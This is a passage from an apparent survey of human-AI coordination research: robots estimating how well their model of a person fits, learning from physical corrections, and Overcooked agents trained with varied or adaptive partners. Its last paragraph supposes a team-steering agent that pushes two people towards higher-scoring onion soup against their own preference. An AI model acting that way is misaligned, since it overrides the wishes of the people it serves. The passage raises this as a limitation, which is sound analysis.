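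Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, added conversation to the assistance game. Their system, REVOIR, uses a language model to generate the user's possible answers. Like COIL, it asks only if the expected benefit outweighs the downside of asking. But if the user can correct the assistant afterwards, REVOIR also includes what it would learn from a correction in the value of acting now. In a test on ambiguous factual questions, allowing corrections led REVOIR to ask fewer questions and to need fewer clarifications in total, counting the corrections, whereas the other methods needed more. By the same logic, a Minecraft assistant should often place a block without asking, because the block is easy to break, while a robot about to glue a part has more reason to ask.

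REVOIR also planned simulated cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. After receiving examples of some users' preferences, it satisfied 59% of preferences for those users and 56% for new ones. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. All the users were simulated, and REVOIR asked all its questions before it started cooking, so the test provides little evidence about asking questions in the middle of a job.

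People talk a lot when they build together. *MDC-R* (2025) describes 509 conversations, averaging 30 utterances each, from another Minecraft task, in which one person sees the target structure but can only talk, and the other builds without seeing it. These conversations could help researchers train an assistant that talks, although in this task the person who knows the plan never places a block.

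Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a version of the game for chatbots in which messages count as actions and a language model plays the human. They expect the assistant to learn to ask clarifying questions because the answers would help it earn more reward. The simulated human would have to answer as people do, including when they are busy or haven't decided what they want. If it always answered quickly and clearly, the assistant would learn to ask more often than real people would find useful.

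## People whose behaviour fits none of the robot's hypotheses

A person walking towards a door steps round a coffee spill. A small drone crossing the same room has the door's location but can't detect the spill. Its partner model assumes that people walk straight to their goal, so the detour looks like a series of poor choices. If the drone keeps relying on the model, it will predict that the person will return to the straight line at any moment, and it may fly into the space they are about to enter.

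The person is acting sensibly, but none of the robot's hypotheses includes a wet floor. To detect this kind of misspecification, the robot needs to measure how well even its best hypothesis explains what the person is doing. Comparing the listed goals with one another can't reveal the problem.

### Using β to measure trust in the model

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) used β to measure how well the model explains the person's current behaviour, rather than how reliable the person is. The robot assigns a probability to each of several values of β and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each action the person takes.

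Suppose the person chooses between two actions at each step, and the model scores the expected action one point higher than the other. The expected action then has a probability of 0.953 if β is 3 and 0.5 if β is 0.

When the person takes the unexpected action, the odds of β = 0 grow more than tenfold, because that action has a probability of 0.5 at β = 0 but only 0.047 at β = 3. From even odds, the probability of β = 0 rises to about 0.91, and a second unexpected action raises it to about 0.99. An expected action is fairly likely at either value, so it only about halves the odds. It takes four expected actions to offset one unexpected action.

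After a long walk that matched its predictions, a robot can be slow to detect that its hypotheses no longer fit. After ten expected actions, this robot would need four unexpected ones before its belief in β = 0 passed 90%. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the belief drift back towards even odds between observations, much as a filter for changing goals does. If it moves a tenth of the way back each time, two unexpected actions are enough.

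### How low trust widens the predictions

Suppose the walker can veer left, go straight on or veer right at each step, and going straight is worth 1 more than either alternative. The chance that they veer left three times in a row is less than 0.01% at β = 3 and 3.7% at β = 0. The drone rejects any point on its path where the chance of a collision is above 1%, so it can use the space three steps to the left when its confidence in the model is high (β = 3) but not when it is low (β = 0). When it is unsure of β, it averages the predictions, weighting each by the probability it assigns to that value of β.

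The 1% limit applies to each moment separately. A path with a 0.9% risk at each of ten moments would pass, although its total risk could be as high as 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic, and rely on the drone to replan as new predictions arrive.

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone, so the people could not react to it. They compared a drone that estimated β with one that relied heavily on its model of the person (β fixed at 10) and one that hardly relied on it (β fixed at 0.05). When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people walked round a spill, the drone that estimated β generally stayed further from them than the other two and reached its destination sooner. When people headed for a goal that wasn't on the drone's list, all three kept similar distances,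 but the drone that estimated β was several seconds faster. The researchers also demonstrated the system with a physical drone.

Surprisingly, the drone with permanently low trust flew closer to people at the spill. This may be because it spread its predictions over so many paths that each had a very low probability. In the example above, the chance of five left turns in a row at β = 0 is only 0.4%, so the drone could use that space even though it could not predict where the person was going.

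### How long detection takes

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated how quickly a robot could discover that its model was wrong. Using a simulated bookshop and no participants, they searched for the sequence of human actions that would bring the robot's belief in β = 0 to 90% as fast as possible. The robot assumed that a person walking at 0.6 metres per second was heading for the door.

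Starting from even odds, the robot took between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds to detect that its model was wrong, depending on where the person began. In that time it made two to six observations, one every 0.45 seconds, and the person could walk 0.5 to 1.6 metres. These are best-case times. Detection would usually take longer with a real person, who isn't trying to show the robot its error.

The robot was quickest to detect behaviour outside its hypotheses in the open space near the door, where a person could walk away from the door. It was slower in a cramped corner, where shelves left few ways to walk and any of them might have been the start of a route to the door. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore recommend that robots be more cautious in tight spaces, although robots also have the least room to keep their distance there.

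An optimistic prior slows detection further. The table shows the earlier two-action example with different starting beliefs and no drift back towards even odds.

| Starting probability of β = 0 | After one surprise | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 54% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 53% | 92% |

A designer who has tested a model thoroughly may feel justified in starting at 1%. The robot will then raise fewer false alarms, but it will need three surprises instead of one to reach the same conclusion.

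### Drivers who don't follow the model

A self-driving car has less time to find out that a person's behaviour fits none of its hypotheses. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) studies safety monitors, programs that take over from a car's ordinary planner when a collision is about to become unavoidable. The usual monitor guards against anything the other driver could physically do, which is safe but often stops the car from merging when the other driver would have made room.

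Their monitor uses a partner model in which the other driver either leads, expecting the robot car to give way, or follows and makes room for it. The monitor ignores manoeuvres that are very unlikely under this model. It also estimates β. When β is low, all manoeuvres become about equally likely, so the monitor goes back to guarding against all of them.

The researchers tested this on simulated drivers entering a roundabout, with 20 interactions for each type of driver. The distracted driver held the controls constant and ignored the robot car. The table shows how often the monitor overrode the planner.

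| Simulated driver | Monitor that guards against everything | Monitor that estimates β |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Follows it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 |

There were no collisions with either monitor. The monitor that estimated β intervened far less often than the usual one when the driver roughly fitted the model, and almost as often when the driver was distracted. The pattern was the same on a simulated highway. When Tian and colleagues removed the estimate of β and made the monitor rely completely on its model, its override rate with the distracted driver fell to 11.3, but the cars collided in 25% of the interactions.

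They also kept the estimate of β but replaced the model with one in which drivers ignore the robot car. Drivers who made room for the car therefore looked irrational, so β stayed low and the override rate was 24.7, slightly higher than with no model. Estimating β protects a robot from a bad model, but the robot still needs a good model to work efficiently.

Many newer predictors are neural networks, which have no reward function for β to multiply. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) use β to adjust the variance of the predictions instead. Their predictor, Trajectron++, gives an average and a spread for a driver's steering and acceleration. They divide the variance by β, which is 1 at full trust in the predictor and 0.03 at the lowest, where the standard deviation is nearly six times as large.

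The researchers replayed two recorded traffic scenes that the network predicted badly, with a simulated robot car approaching at 21 metres per second. In one, a driver made a U-turn from the rightmost lane. The car that estimated β detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and braked gently to a halt. The car that relied on the network detected it at 10 metres. It needed 22 metres to stop even with maximum braking, so it came to rest in the junction and hit the other car. In the other scene, a driver pulled out past a stop sign, and the two simulated cars reacted at 48 and 6 metres respectively, with the same outcomes.

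The researchers picked both scenes because the predictor was likely to fail in them, and set the lowest β by hand so that the car performed safely in both. The results show that the method can help when a prediction fails, but they don't measure how often the car would brake for no reason in ordinary traffic.

### Pushing the robot to correct it

In these examples, the robot only has to keep out of the person's way. A robot that is learning the person's objective risks inferring the wrong one from behaviour it can't explain.

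A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee to a table, and the person sitting beside it thinks the arm is too high, so they push it down. Most robot arms yield to a push and then return to the planned path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, argue that the push is evidence about what the person wants. Their robot works out the path that the person seems to be asking for by bending its own path smoothly in the direction of the push. It then compares the two:

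new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

Here α sets how fast the robot learns. If the bent path scores 0.4 higher on closeness to the table and α is 0.5, the weight on that feature rises by 0.2. The robot replans the rest of the movement with the new weights, so it stays low after the person lets go. It will also stay low at any other table further on.

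People can't push a robot arm precisely. Someone who pulls it down may also pull it towards themselves, and the robot would wrongly learn that they want the cup close to their body. Losey and colleagues therefore tested a version that changes only the weight of the feature the push altered most. In 100 simulations with an error-prone simulated human, the robot that changed one weight at a time needed corrections at 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 for the robot that changed them all. Some of the extra corrections undid what the robot had mistakenly learned from earlier ones. When the simulated human pushed perfectly, the two versions did equally well.

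Ten people then each worked with two versions of a physical robot arm, one that learned from their pushes and one that only yielded to them. The arm held the cup at an angle, carried it too high, or passed over a laptop. People spent significantly less time and effort correcting the robot that learned, and they preferred it.

The researchers chose the objective in each task and showed participants the desired movement. The robot already had the feature it needed and only had to learn that feature's weight. The study is therefore good evidence that people can teach a robot by pushing it, but it doesn't show what happens when people care about something the robot has no feature for.

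### Corrections that no known objective explains

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when a person's behaviour fits none of the robot's hypotheses. Suppose a person twists the robot's arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot can learn only how close the cup should be to the table. The twist also moves the cup slightly up or down. A robot that assumes every push reflects a preference it can learn concludes that the person cares about height. In an example with a physical arm, such a robot kept changing the height of the cup, and its path wavered.

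Bobu and colleagues' robot first estimates how efficient the push was:

estimated β = k / [2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

In this formula, u is the person's push, and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is how much they dislike effort. Suppose the person's push has a squared force of 10. If they push straight down, a squared force of 9 might have changed the arm's height just as much, which leaves a difference of 1. If they twist the arm, a squared force of 2 might have been enough to change the height by the same amount, which leaves a difference of 8. The estimated β for the twist is one-eighth of that for the downward push, because most of the effort in the twist went into something the robot has no feature for.

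The robot converts this estimate into a probability that its known features explain the push. The researchers calibrated the conversion on pushes from people they had told what to correct, so they knew which pushes those features could explain. The robot then multiplies its usual change in the weights by this probability, so a probability of 0.1 gives a tenth of the usual change. In the cup example, this kept the arm's path smooth, although the robot still didn't learn to hold the cup upright.

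When people give complete demonstrations, the robot has time for a fuller calculation and keeps a joint belief over objectives and values of β. Twelve people guided an arm around a laptop. The robot had a feature for the laptop, and its belief settled on the right objective with a high β. Another demonstration, which was simulated, kept the cup away from the person's body. The robot had no feature for this, and its belief spread over every objective at the lowest values of β. Bobu and colleagues suggest that if β is low for all objectives, a robot sharing a task should stop and ask for clarification, while one that is only corrected occasionally could ignore the correction.

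The method fails when a wrong explanation happens to fit well. Suppose the person pushes the cup straight down because there is a lamp above it. The push is also an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table, so the robot estimates a high β and confidently learns the wrong preference. Bobu and colleagues warn that this gets worse as the robot's set of possible objectives grows, since a larger set is more likely to contain a plausible explanation for any single push. The robot would then need many varied corrections to detect that no single objective explains them all.

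### Preparing for several behaviours at once

A robot can also choose a plan that will work whichever way the person behaves. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a robot car turning left across the path of an oncoming driver, who might go straight on or turn. One version of the car guarded against both possibilities throughout its plan. Two others used contingency planning, in which the car guards against both at first and then commits to a plan for whichever action the driver seems to be taking.

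If the car commits before it has seen enough, it may no longer have a path that is safe in both cases. Bajcsy and colleagues calculated the longest the car could need to become 90% sure of the driver's goal, and had it commit after that long. The table gives averages over different starting speeds and goals. In the two versions that commit, the car starts out treating both goals as equally likely.

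| Plan | Distance left to the robot car's goal | Smallest gap between cars |
|---|---|---|
| Guard against both throughout | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Commit after 0.33 seconds | 6.10 m | −0.76 m (collision) |
| Commit after the calculated time | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |

The car that waited for the calculated time got closest to its goal and still kept a positive gap on average. It did so even when its initial belief favoured the wrong goal, though it then made less progress.

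However, the plan covers only the hypotheses on the robot's list. The car prepared for a driver who might go straight or turn left, and the calculation assumed that the driver would never do anything too unlikely given their true goal. A driver who stopped in the junction to look at a map would fit neither assumption. The monitor that guards against everything would cover this driver too, but it interrupts the robot far more often.

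### What if it was only a slip?

A robot that sees one surprising action can't tell whether the person made a mistake or its model of the person is wrong. Each of the four responses has different drawbacks in these two cases.

| Response | If the person slipped | If the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the predictions | The robot keeps back until trust returns | The robot is safer, but still doesn't know what the person wants |
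| Ignore the input | No cost | The person has to keep correcting the robot |
| Plan for a range of behaviours | No extra cost, since the robot was already being careful | Works if the range includes the person's behaviour |
| Ask | An unnecessary interruption | An interruption that may reveal what is missing |

After a slip, the robot in the first example needs to see four expected actions before it rates its model as more likely to be reliable than not. At the bookshop's rate of observation, that takes just under two seconds. A drone loses little by staying back for that long, but a robot that fetches parts ahead of time might not have the next one ready. In the driving simulations, the monitor that estimated β also overrode the planner more often with drivers who made errors, at a rate of 7.3 compared with 4.7 for drivers who made none. Some of that increase probably came from the driving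 itself being less safe.

How quickly trust returns also depends on the lowest value of β that the robot considers. In Nakamura and Bansal's method, an action exactly at the centre of the prediction makes low trust about 33 times less likely if the lowest β is 0.03, but only about 3 times less likely if it is 0.3. A robot that allows for more extreme behaviour therefore recovers sooner, because its predictions would be less likely to be accurate by chance. Nakamura and Bansal saw the same pattern in the U-turn scene.

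A robot that asked after every surprise would soon become annoying. Someone who fits the model perfectly at β = 3 still does the unexpected thing 4.7% of the time, so the robot would ask about five pointless questions in every hundred actions. If it asks only after two surprises in a row, and the person's slips are independent, false alarms drop to about one in 450 actions. A person walking round a spill will usually produce several surprises in a row, so waiting for the second delays the question only a moment. At a workbench, having fewer false alarms is worth the delay, but a car travelling at 21 metres per second and observed every half-second covers over ten metres before the next observation.

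The best response therefore depends on how much harm a delay can do. When a collision is possible, the robot should widen its predictions at the first surprise, since it can easily reverse this if the person only slipped. When the robot is learning an objective, it has less reason to hurry. It can discount an occasional push and, if more follow, ask the person about them. Of the four responses, only asking can add a hypothesis the robot lacked, as when the aeroplane robot asked its partner about a missing feature. This works only if the robot can represent the answer.

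BALI, a newer robot, can also add dishes to its list, but this doesn't enable it to detect when one is missing. AssistanceZero could estimate β by comparing its predictions of the person's next action with what the person does. If β fell, the assistant could place fewer blocks until its predictions improved.

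## Experiments on whether a model of the partner improves performance

The AssistanceZero study left open how much an agent's practice partner matters to the real people it later works with. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) examined that question in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where each agent is a program that controls one cook. Some agents practised with copies of themselves, and others with a model that imitates people. The researchers then paired both kinds with real players.

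Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, interact with whatever is in front of it, or stand still. A game lasts 400 steps. Both cooks know the objective, so each only has to predict how the other will pursue it. There are five kitchens, which make this hard in different ways. In one, the cooks keep getting in each other's way, and in another, neither can serve a soup without the other's help.

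### Practising with copies

Self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself, had already produced programs that beat experts at Go and StarCraft. Carroll and colleagues argue that competition hides a weakness of this method. In one of their examples, a program playing a competitive game chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the program chooses the move that earns 8 points if its partner replies perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1 point, the worst possible result.

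Self-play agents can also develop habits that no person shares. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only the top one. When a human partner began filling the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one.

### Agents that practised with a model of people

The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split them in half. They trained a model on each half by behaviour cloning, in which a neural network learns to predict a person's next action from the state of the game. The new agents practised with one model, and the other stood in for a person in the tests.

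Practising with the human model from the start worked badly in most kitchens, because the agents learned to let the model do all the cooking. The researchers therefore started the agents in self-play, where they practised with copies of themselves, and gradually replaced the copies with the human model.

Self-play agents scored very well with their own copies, but with the test model they struggled to match even an agent that imitated people. Agents from population-based training, in which three agents practise with one another, struggled too. The agent that had practised with the human model did much better and came closer to the "gold standard", an agent that had practised with the test model itself. Even the gold standard scored less than two self-play copies playing together, because the test model was a slower partner.

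Next, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one of three agents. The agent that had practised with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as high as the better alternative in the other two. Overall, its advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations.

The size of this advantage also depends on which games are included. Some participants, who knew that their partner was an AI, mostly watched it or got in its way. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, either for this reason or because they were incomplete. When they included the uncooperative games, the advantage over population-based training was still significant, but the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The exclusions were spread fairly evenly over the three agents, so they probably didn't favour one of them. The uncooperative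 games are still relevant, though, because some people at home or at work will also test a new robot by getting in its way.

The advantage may have shrunk for at least two reasons. The practice model and the test model were built from the same group of players with the same method, so they probably resembled each other more than either resembled a new person. People also adapt, which the test model could not do. After a few collisions, they learned which way a self-play agent carried its soup and kept out of its way. This helped the self-play agents most, because people had less to get used to with the agent trained with the practice model.

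### The same model helped one agent and hurt another

Carroll and colleagues also tried agents that planned ahead instead of learning by practice. One used receding-horizon planning to choose the best joint moves for both cooks, on the assumption that its partner would make perfect moves. It did poorly with the test model, mainly because it planned for a much faster partner. A planner given the test model's exact behavior did much better. But a planner that used the practice model to predict the test model sometimes did far worse than the first planner.

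The learning agent gained from the same practice model, so the model's errors can't be the whole explanation. To keep planning manageable, the researchers had made every cook always take its most likely action. With no random moves, two cooks who blocked each other could repeat the same actions until the game ended. A small error in the partner model could then keep them from making any more soups. This comparison covers only the two kitchens where planning was feasible, and it involved no real people.

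*Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) also found that a poor human model hurt an agent that learned by practice. The task was harder because the agents had to work in kitchens they had never seen, and the human models received the full state of the game instead of a short list of hand-picked features. A behaviour-cloning model trained from scratch never delivered a soup when paired with itself. Agents that practised with this model did worse with a simulated human than agents trained by self-play did.

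This problem did not show up in the prediction scores. The model predicted the simulated human's actions about as well as much more capable models did, because people in this fast game stand still for about 55% of the steps. Even a model that never cooked anything and always predicted "wait" would be right more than half the time.

Yang and colleagues improved the model by training a self-play agent on the human data. The agent already knew how to cook, so it only had to learn how people differ from a good player. Agents that practised with the resulting models scored best in almost all of the five test kitchens, though sometimes only slightly. All the humans in these experiments were simulated.

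### Predicting where a person will go next

Carroll and colleagues' model describes a typical player, and the agent never works out what a particular partner is about to do. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) tested whether that kind of inference helps. In its online game, a person and an on-screen robot had to complete tasks at five or six locations as quickly as possible. Either could do some of the tasks alone, but others needed both to be there at once.

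Each participant worked with three robots. The fixed robot made one plan for the team and changed it only when it became impossible to follow. The reactive robot replanned each time the person reached a location. The predictive robot replanned while the person was still on the way. For half the participants, the predictive robot received the person's destination from the game. For the other half, it inferred the destination from the person's path with Bayes' rule, on the assumption that people usually move closer to their goal.

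Each time the robot inferred the person's goal, it looked for the fastest way to divide the remaining tasks, assuming the person would go to that goal first. The results below come from 196 people, who each completed 15 layouts with each robot. Times and ratings are shown as differences from those for the reactive robot, and the ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| Robot | Time per layout | Average rating | Both partners went for the same task |
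|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.52 s slower | 0.72 lower | 18.1% |
| Reactive | – | – | 14.6% |
| Predictive, inferring the goal | 0.47 s faster | 0.91 higher | 8.6% |
| Predictive, told the goal | 0.69 s faster | 1.44 higher | 1.5% |

The robot that inferred the person's goal was wrong 27% of the time, but it still saved about two-thirds as much time as the robot that always had the correct goal. Its mistakes did little harm here because it kept correcting its plan. It also assumed that the person would act optimally after reaching the current goal, and when they didn't, it made a new plan from wherever they were.

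The savings were small, about seven seconds over all 15 layouts, but people preferred the predictive robots to the reactive one, and this preference grew as they played. Years later, the aeroplane study found a similar result, with only 5% less waiting but much better ratings of the robot.

Two features of the design limit how far the result applies to physical robots. Participants only clicked on their next goal, and the game moved their character along a curved path designed by the researchers, so the robot never had to interpret a real person's movements. The researchers also picked layouts that they expected to favour either the predictive robot or the reactive one, and included some of each. The choice of robot might matter less in randomly chosen layouts.

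### Modelling a purpose or copying behaviour

Liu and colleagues' robot treats the person as someone trying to get somewhere, while behaviour cloning only learns which action tends to follow which situation. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, compared these two kinds of partner model in a driving simulation where a program played the human driver. One model assumed that the driver was maximising a reward, such as making progress without hitting anything, and learned the reward's weights by inverse reinforcement learning. The other was a neural network that predicted the driver's actions directly.

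A robot car with a human driver behind it is approaching two trucks that block the middle and right lanes. The best move is to merge into the left lane in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. Both partner models started with data from the human driving alone, which didn't show how the driver reacts to another car.

With the reward model, the robot car made the right move from the start. The model already included a penalty for getting close to other cars, so it predicted that the human would slow down if the robot car merged. The neural network predicted that the human would drive on regardless, so the robot car waited and merged behind.

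More data did not necessarily fix this. Swamy and colleagues first gave the network examples of the human reacting to a car that drove past at constant speed, and then examples from the robot car's own attempts, but neither helped. Because the robot car predicted that the human would not yield, it never tried to merge in front, so its data never included a driver yielding. A robot at a workbench could have the same problem if it never offered a part early, because it would never learn how people respond.

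The network matched the reward model only when the researchers added examples of the robot car merging correctly, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. A third approach, which learned to drive by trial and error without predicting the human, needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse.

The reward model had an unfair advantage in this test, because its assumptions about the simulated driver were exactly right. Swamy and colleagues therefore changed the driver in eight ways. One version had blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, and another panicked when a car came close. The reward model still gave better results when data were scarce, but with enough of the right data the network caught up in most cases.

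Some of the reward model's robustness was luck. One version of the driver was aggressive and wanted to stay ahead of the robot car. The reward model wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down, so the robot car merged in front. With a correct prediction, the car would have held back, because its planner looked only a short distance ahead. But merging early brought more reward over the whole drive, so the wrong prediction made up for the planner's short horizon. In another task, the two errors might add up instead. Swamy and colleagues expect that a network with enough suitable data will usually outperform a reward model whose assumptions are wrong, although this did not happen in their experiment.

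In an earlier version of the task, the robot car came up behind a slower driver and tried to get them to move over. Almost any prediction about the driver led to the same plan, so the robot could have done well by guessing randomly. A more accurate partner model helps only when a different prediction would change what the robot does.

### Practising with many different partners

Recording people is slow and expensive, and a model of them can be wrong. The main alternative is to have an agent practise with many different artificial partners, to prepare it for working with new people. In a well-known version called Fictitious Co-Play, researchers first train many pairs of agents separately, so that each pair develops its own way of working. They also keep earlier, less skilled versions of these agents. A final agent then practises with partners drawn at random from the whole collection and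 has to adapt to each.

This approach needs no human data and no model of the individual. However, in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out that these partners differ in skill and habits but all have the same objective, to maximise the score.

In one of Yu and colleagues' kitchens, the cooks can make soup from three onions or from three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away. All the partners in the Fictitious Co-Play collection learned to make only onion soup. A person who dislikes onions might fetch tomatoes instead. The agent had never trained with such a partner, and it added onions to the person's tomatoes, making a soup that matched no order.

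Their alternative, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives each practice partner a different reward, a weighted sum of features with randomly chosen weights. The features count events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. If a partner gets 2 points for each tomato and −2 for each onion, three tomatoes earn it 6 points and three onions −6, so it may make tomato soup even though this takes longer. Each of these partners learns alongside a teammate rewarded only for the game score. The researchers then discard partners that behave too much alike. In the experiments, half of the final 36 partners had these random rewards, and the other half played for a high game score.

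Yu and colleagues compared HSP with three methods whose practice partners all played for points. They tested the agents with scripted partners and with 60 volunteers, split into five groups, one for each kitchen. The table covers two of the kitchens: Distant Tomato, described above, and Many Orders, which has three pots.

| Test | Three other methods | HSP |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a script that only adds tomatoes (Distant Tomato) | 16 to 23 | 278 |
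| Score with people who preferred onions (Distant Tomato) | 325 to 344 | 340 |
| Correct additions to a pot of tomatoes, with people (Distant Tomato) | 0 | 1.41 |
| Wrong additions to a pot of tomatoes, with people (Distant Tomato) | 0.37 to 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Score with people (Many Orders) | 317 to 324 | 383 |

HSP's advantage was largest with the tomato script, but that script follows its preference more rigidly than most people would. With people who made onion soup, HSP did no better than the best of the other methods, so learning to help people who prefer tomatoes didn't noticeably make it less helpful to others. In the onion-only kitchens, HSP and the other methods scored about the same with people in the two simpler layouts, but HSP scored higher in the most complicated one. When volunteers played freely and ranked the agents by how much they helped, HSP came first. That ranking is better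 evidence about preferences than the score, since a person who insists on tomatoes will get fewer points with any partner.

These experiments also weaken the case for human data that Carroll and colleagues made in 2019. With the original human models in the two-pot kitchen, Fictitious Co-Play scored 283 from one starting position, while the best previously published score was 141. Yu and colleagues trained each agent for 100 million steps, so better training may account for much of the difference. They didn't report a corresponding score for an agent retrained with a human model, which might have improved as much.

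HSP agents adapt to a partner from the history of the game, but they don't keep an explicit belief about the partner's weights. Such a robot might correctly add a tomato without being able to report that the person prefers tomatoes. Like the aeroplane robot, it couldn't calculate the information gain of a question. If the chosen events leave out something cooks care about, such as keeping one counter clear, none of the practice partners will have that preference.

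### Partners who adapt to the agent

HSP's practice partners have varied preferences, but they don't adapt to the new agent, whereas people in the 2019 study adapted within a single game. One way to use people's ability to adapt is to help them predict the agent. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a separate network to predict an Overcooked agent's next few moves and showed the predictions to the human player as arrows on the screen. Teams performed better with the arrows, and players reported a better understanding of what was going on. The agent stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from changes in how people played.

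An agent can also practise with partners that adapt, but adapting can go wrong when both partners do it at once. Suppose two cooks have to agree on a salad without talking, and each switches to whatever the other tried last. If one starts with potato and the other with lettuce, they still disagree after both switch, and they could go on swapping forever. If just one of them had switched, they would have agreed.

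Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, studied this problem in a version of Overcooked with three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each cook's side of the kitchen, so the team gets nothing unless both choose the same one. They play repeatedly and can change their choice between attempts. NestRL trains an agent in three stages:

1. The researchers write simple cooks that follow fixed rules and ignore their partner.
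2. A second set of cooks learns to adapt to the first.
3. The final agent learns to work with the second set, whose rules for adapting no longer change.

If the last two groups learned together, they might invent a private signal that no person would understand, such as stepping left to mean "potato". Freezing the second group prevents this. Biswas and colleagues proved that such signals cannot develop if the first cooks have none and the later stages learn the best possible response. The final agents learned to wait for their partner in some situations and take the initiative in others.

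In a study with 25 people, NestRL agents completed more tasks than the alternatives did and adapted within a round of repeated attempts. Participants also found them more responsive. These results with real partners are encouraging, but the study was small, and choosing one of three salads requires much simpler mutual adaptation than sharing a workbench.

NestRL comes closer to a partner model than HSP does. Its network condenses the history of play into numbers that guide its actions, and those numbers have to capture how the partner is likely to respond next. But the agent doesn't calculate what its partner believes, and it has trained only with partners that adapt in one way. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people may adapt in other ways. They also cite a proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning method can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner, so any method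 must assume something about how people adapt.

### Steering a team of three

With two people and one agent, the agent also has to adapt to how the two people have learned to work together. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, designed influence-based team steering for this situation. They first train a collection of artificial teams. Each agent earns the game's points plus a bonus for actions that make a teammate more likely to do something important soon. If putting an onion on the counter raises that chance from 30% to 70% for one teammate and leaves it unchanged for the other, the bonus is the average of the two increases, (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2.

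A second network then learns to recognise which of these teams a game most resembles. The researchers use its output to score how promising the current game is:

Q = Σ p(team) × quality of that team

Suppose there are three artificial teams with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the current game resembles them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then Q, the average quality weighted by these probabilities, is 0.36. If the probabilities later become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, Q rises to 0.64. During training, the final agent earns a bonus proportional to that 0.28 rise, so it learns to move its team towards patterns that score well.

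Sheng and Paleja tested the method with 30 people, in teams of two humans and one agent, and recorded 90 games. Teams performed better with the steering agent than with the competing methods. However, 30 people make only 15 pairs, and games played by the same pair are not independent evidence.

The agent recognises how the whole team is working, but doesn't infer what either person wants. In the onion-and-tomato kitchen, the highest-quality patterns would all involve making onion soup. An agent that had learned to steer towards those patterns might help two people who prefer tomato soup score more points by making it harder for them to cook it.
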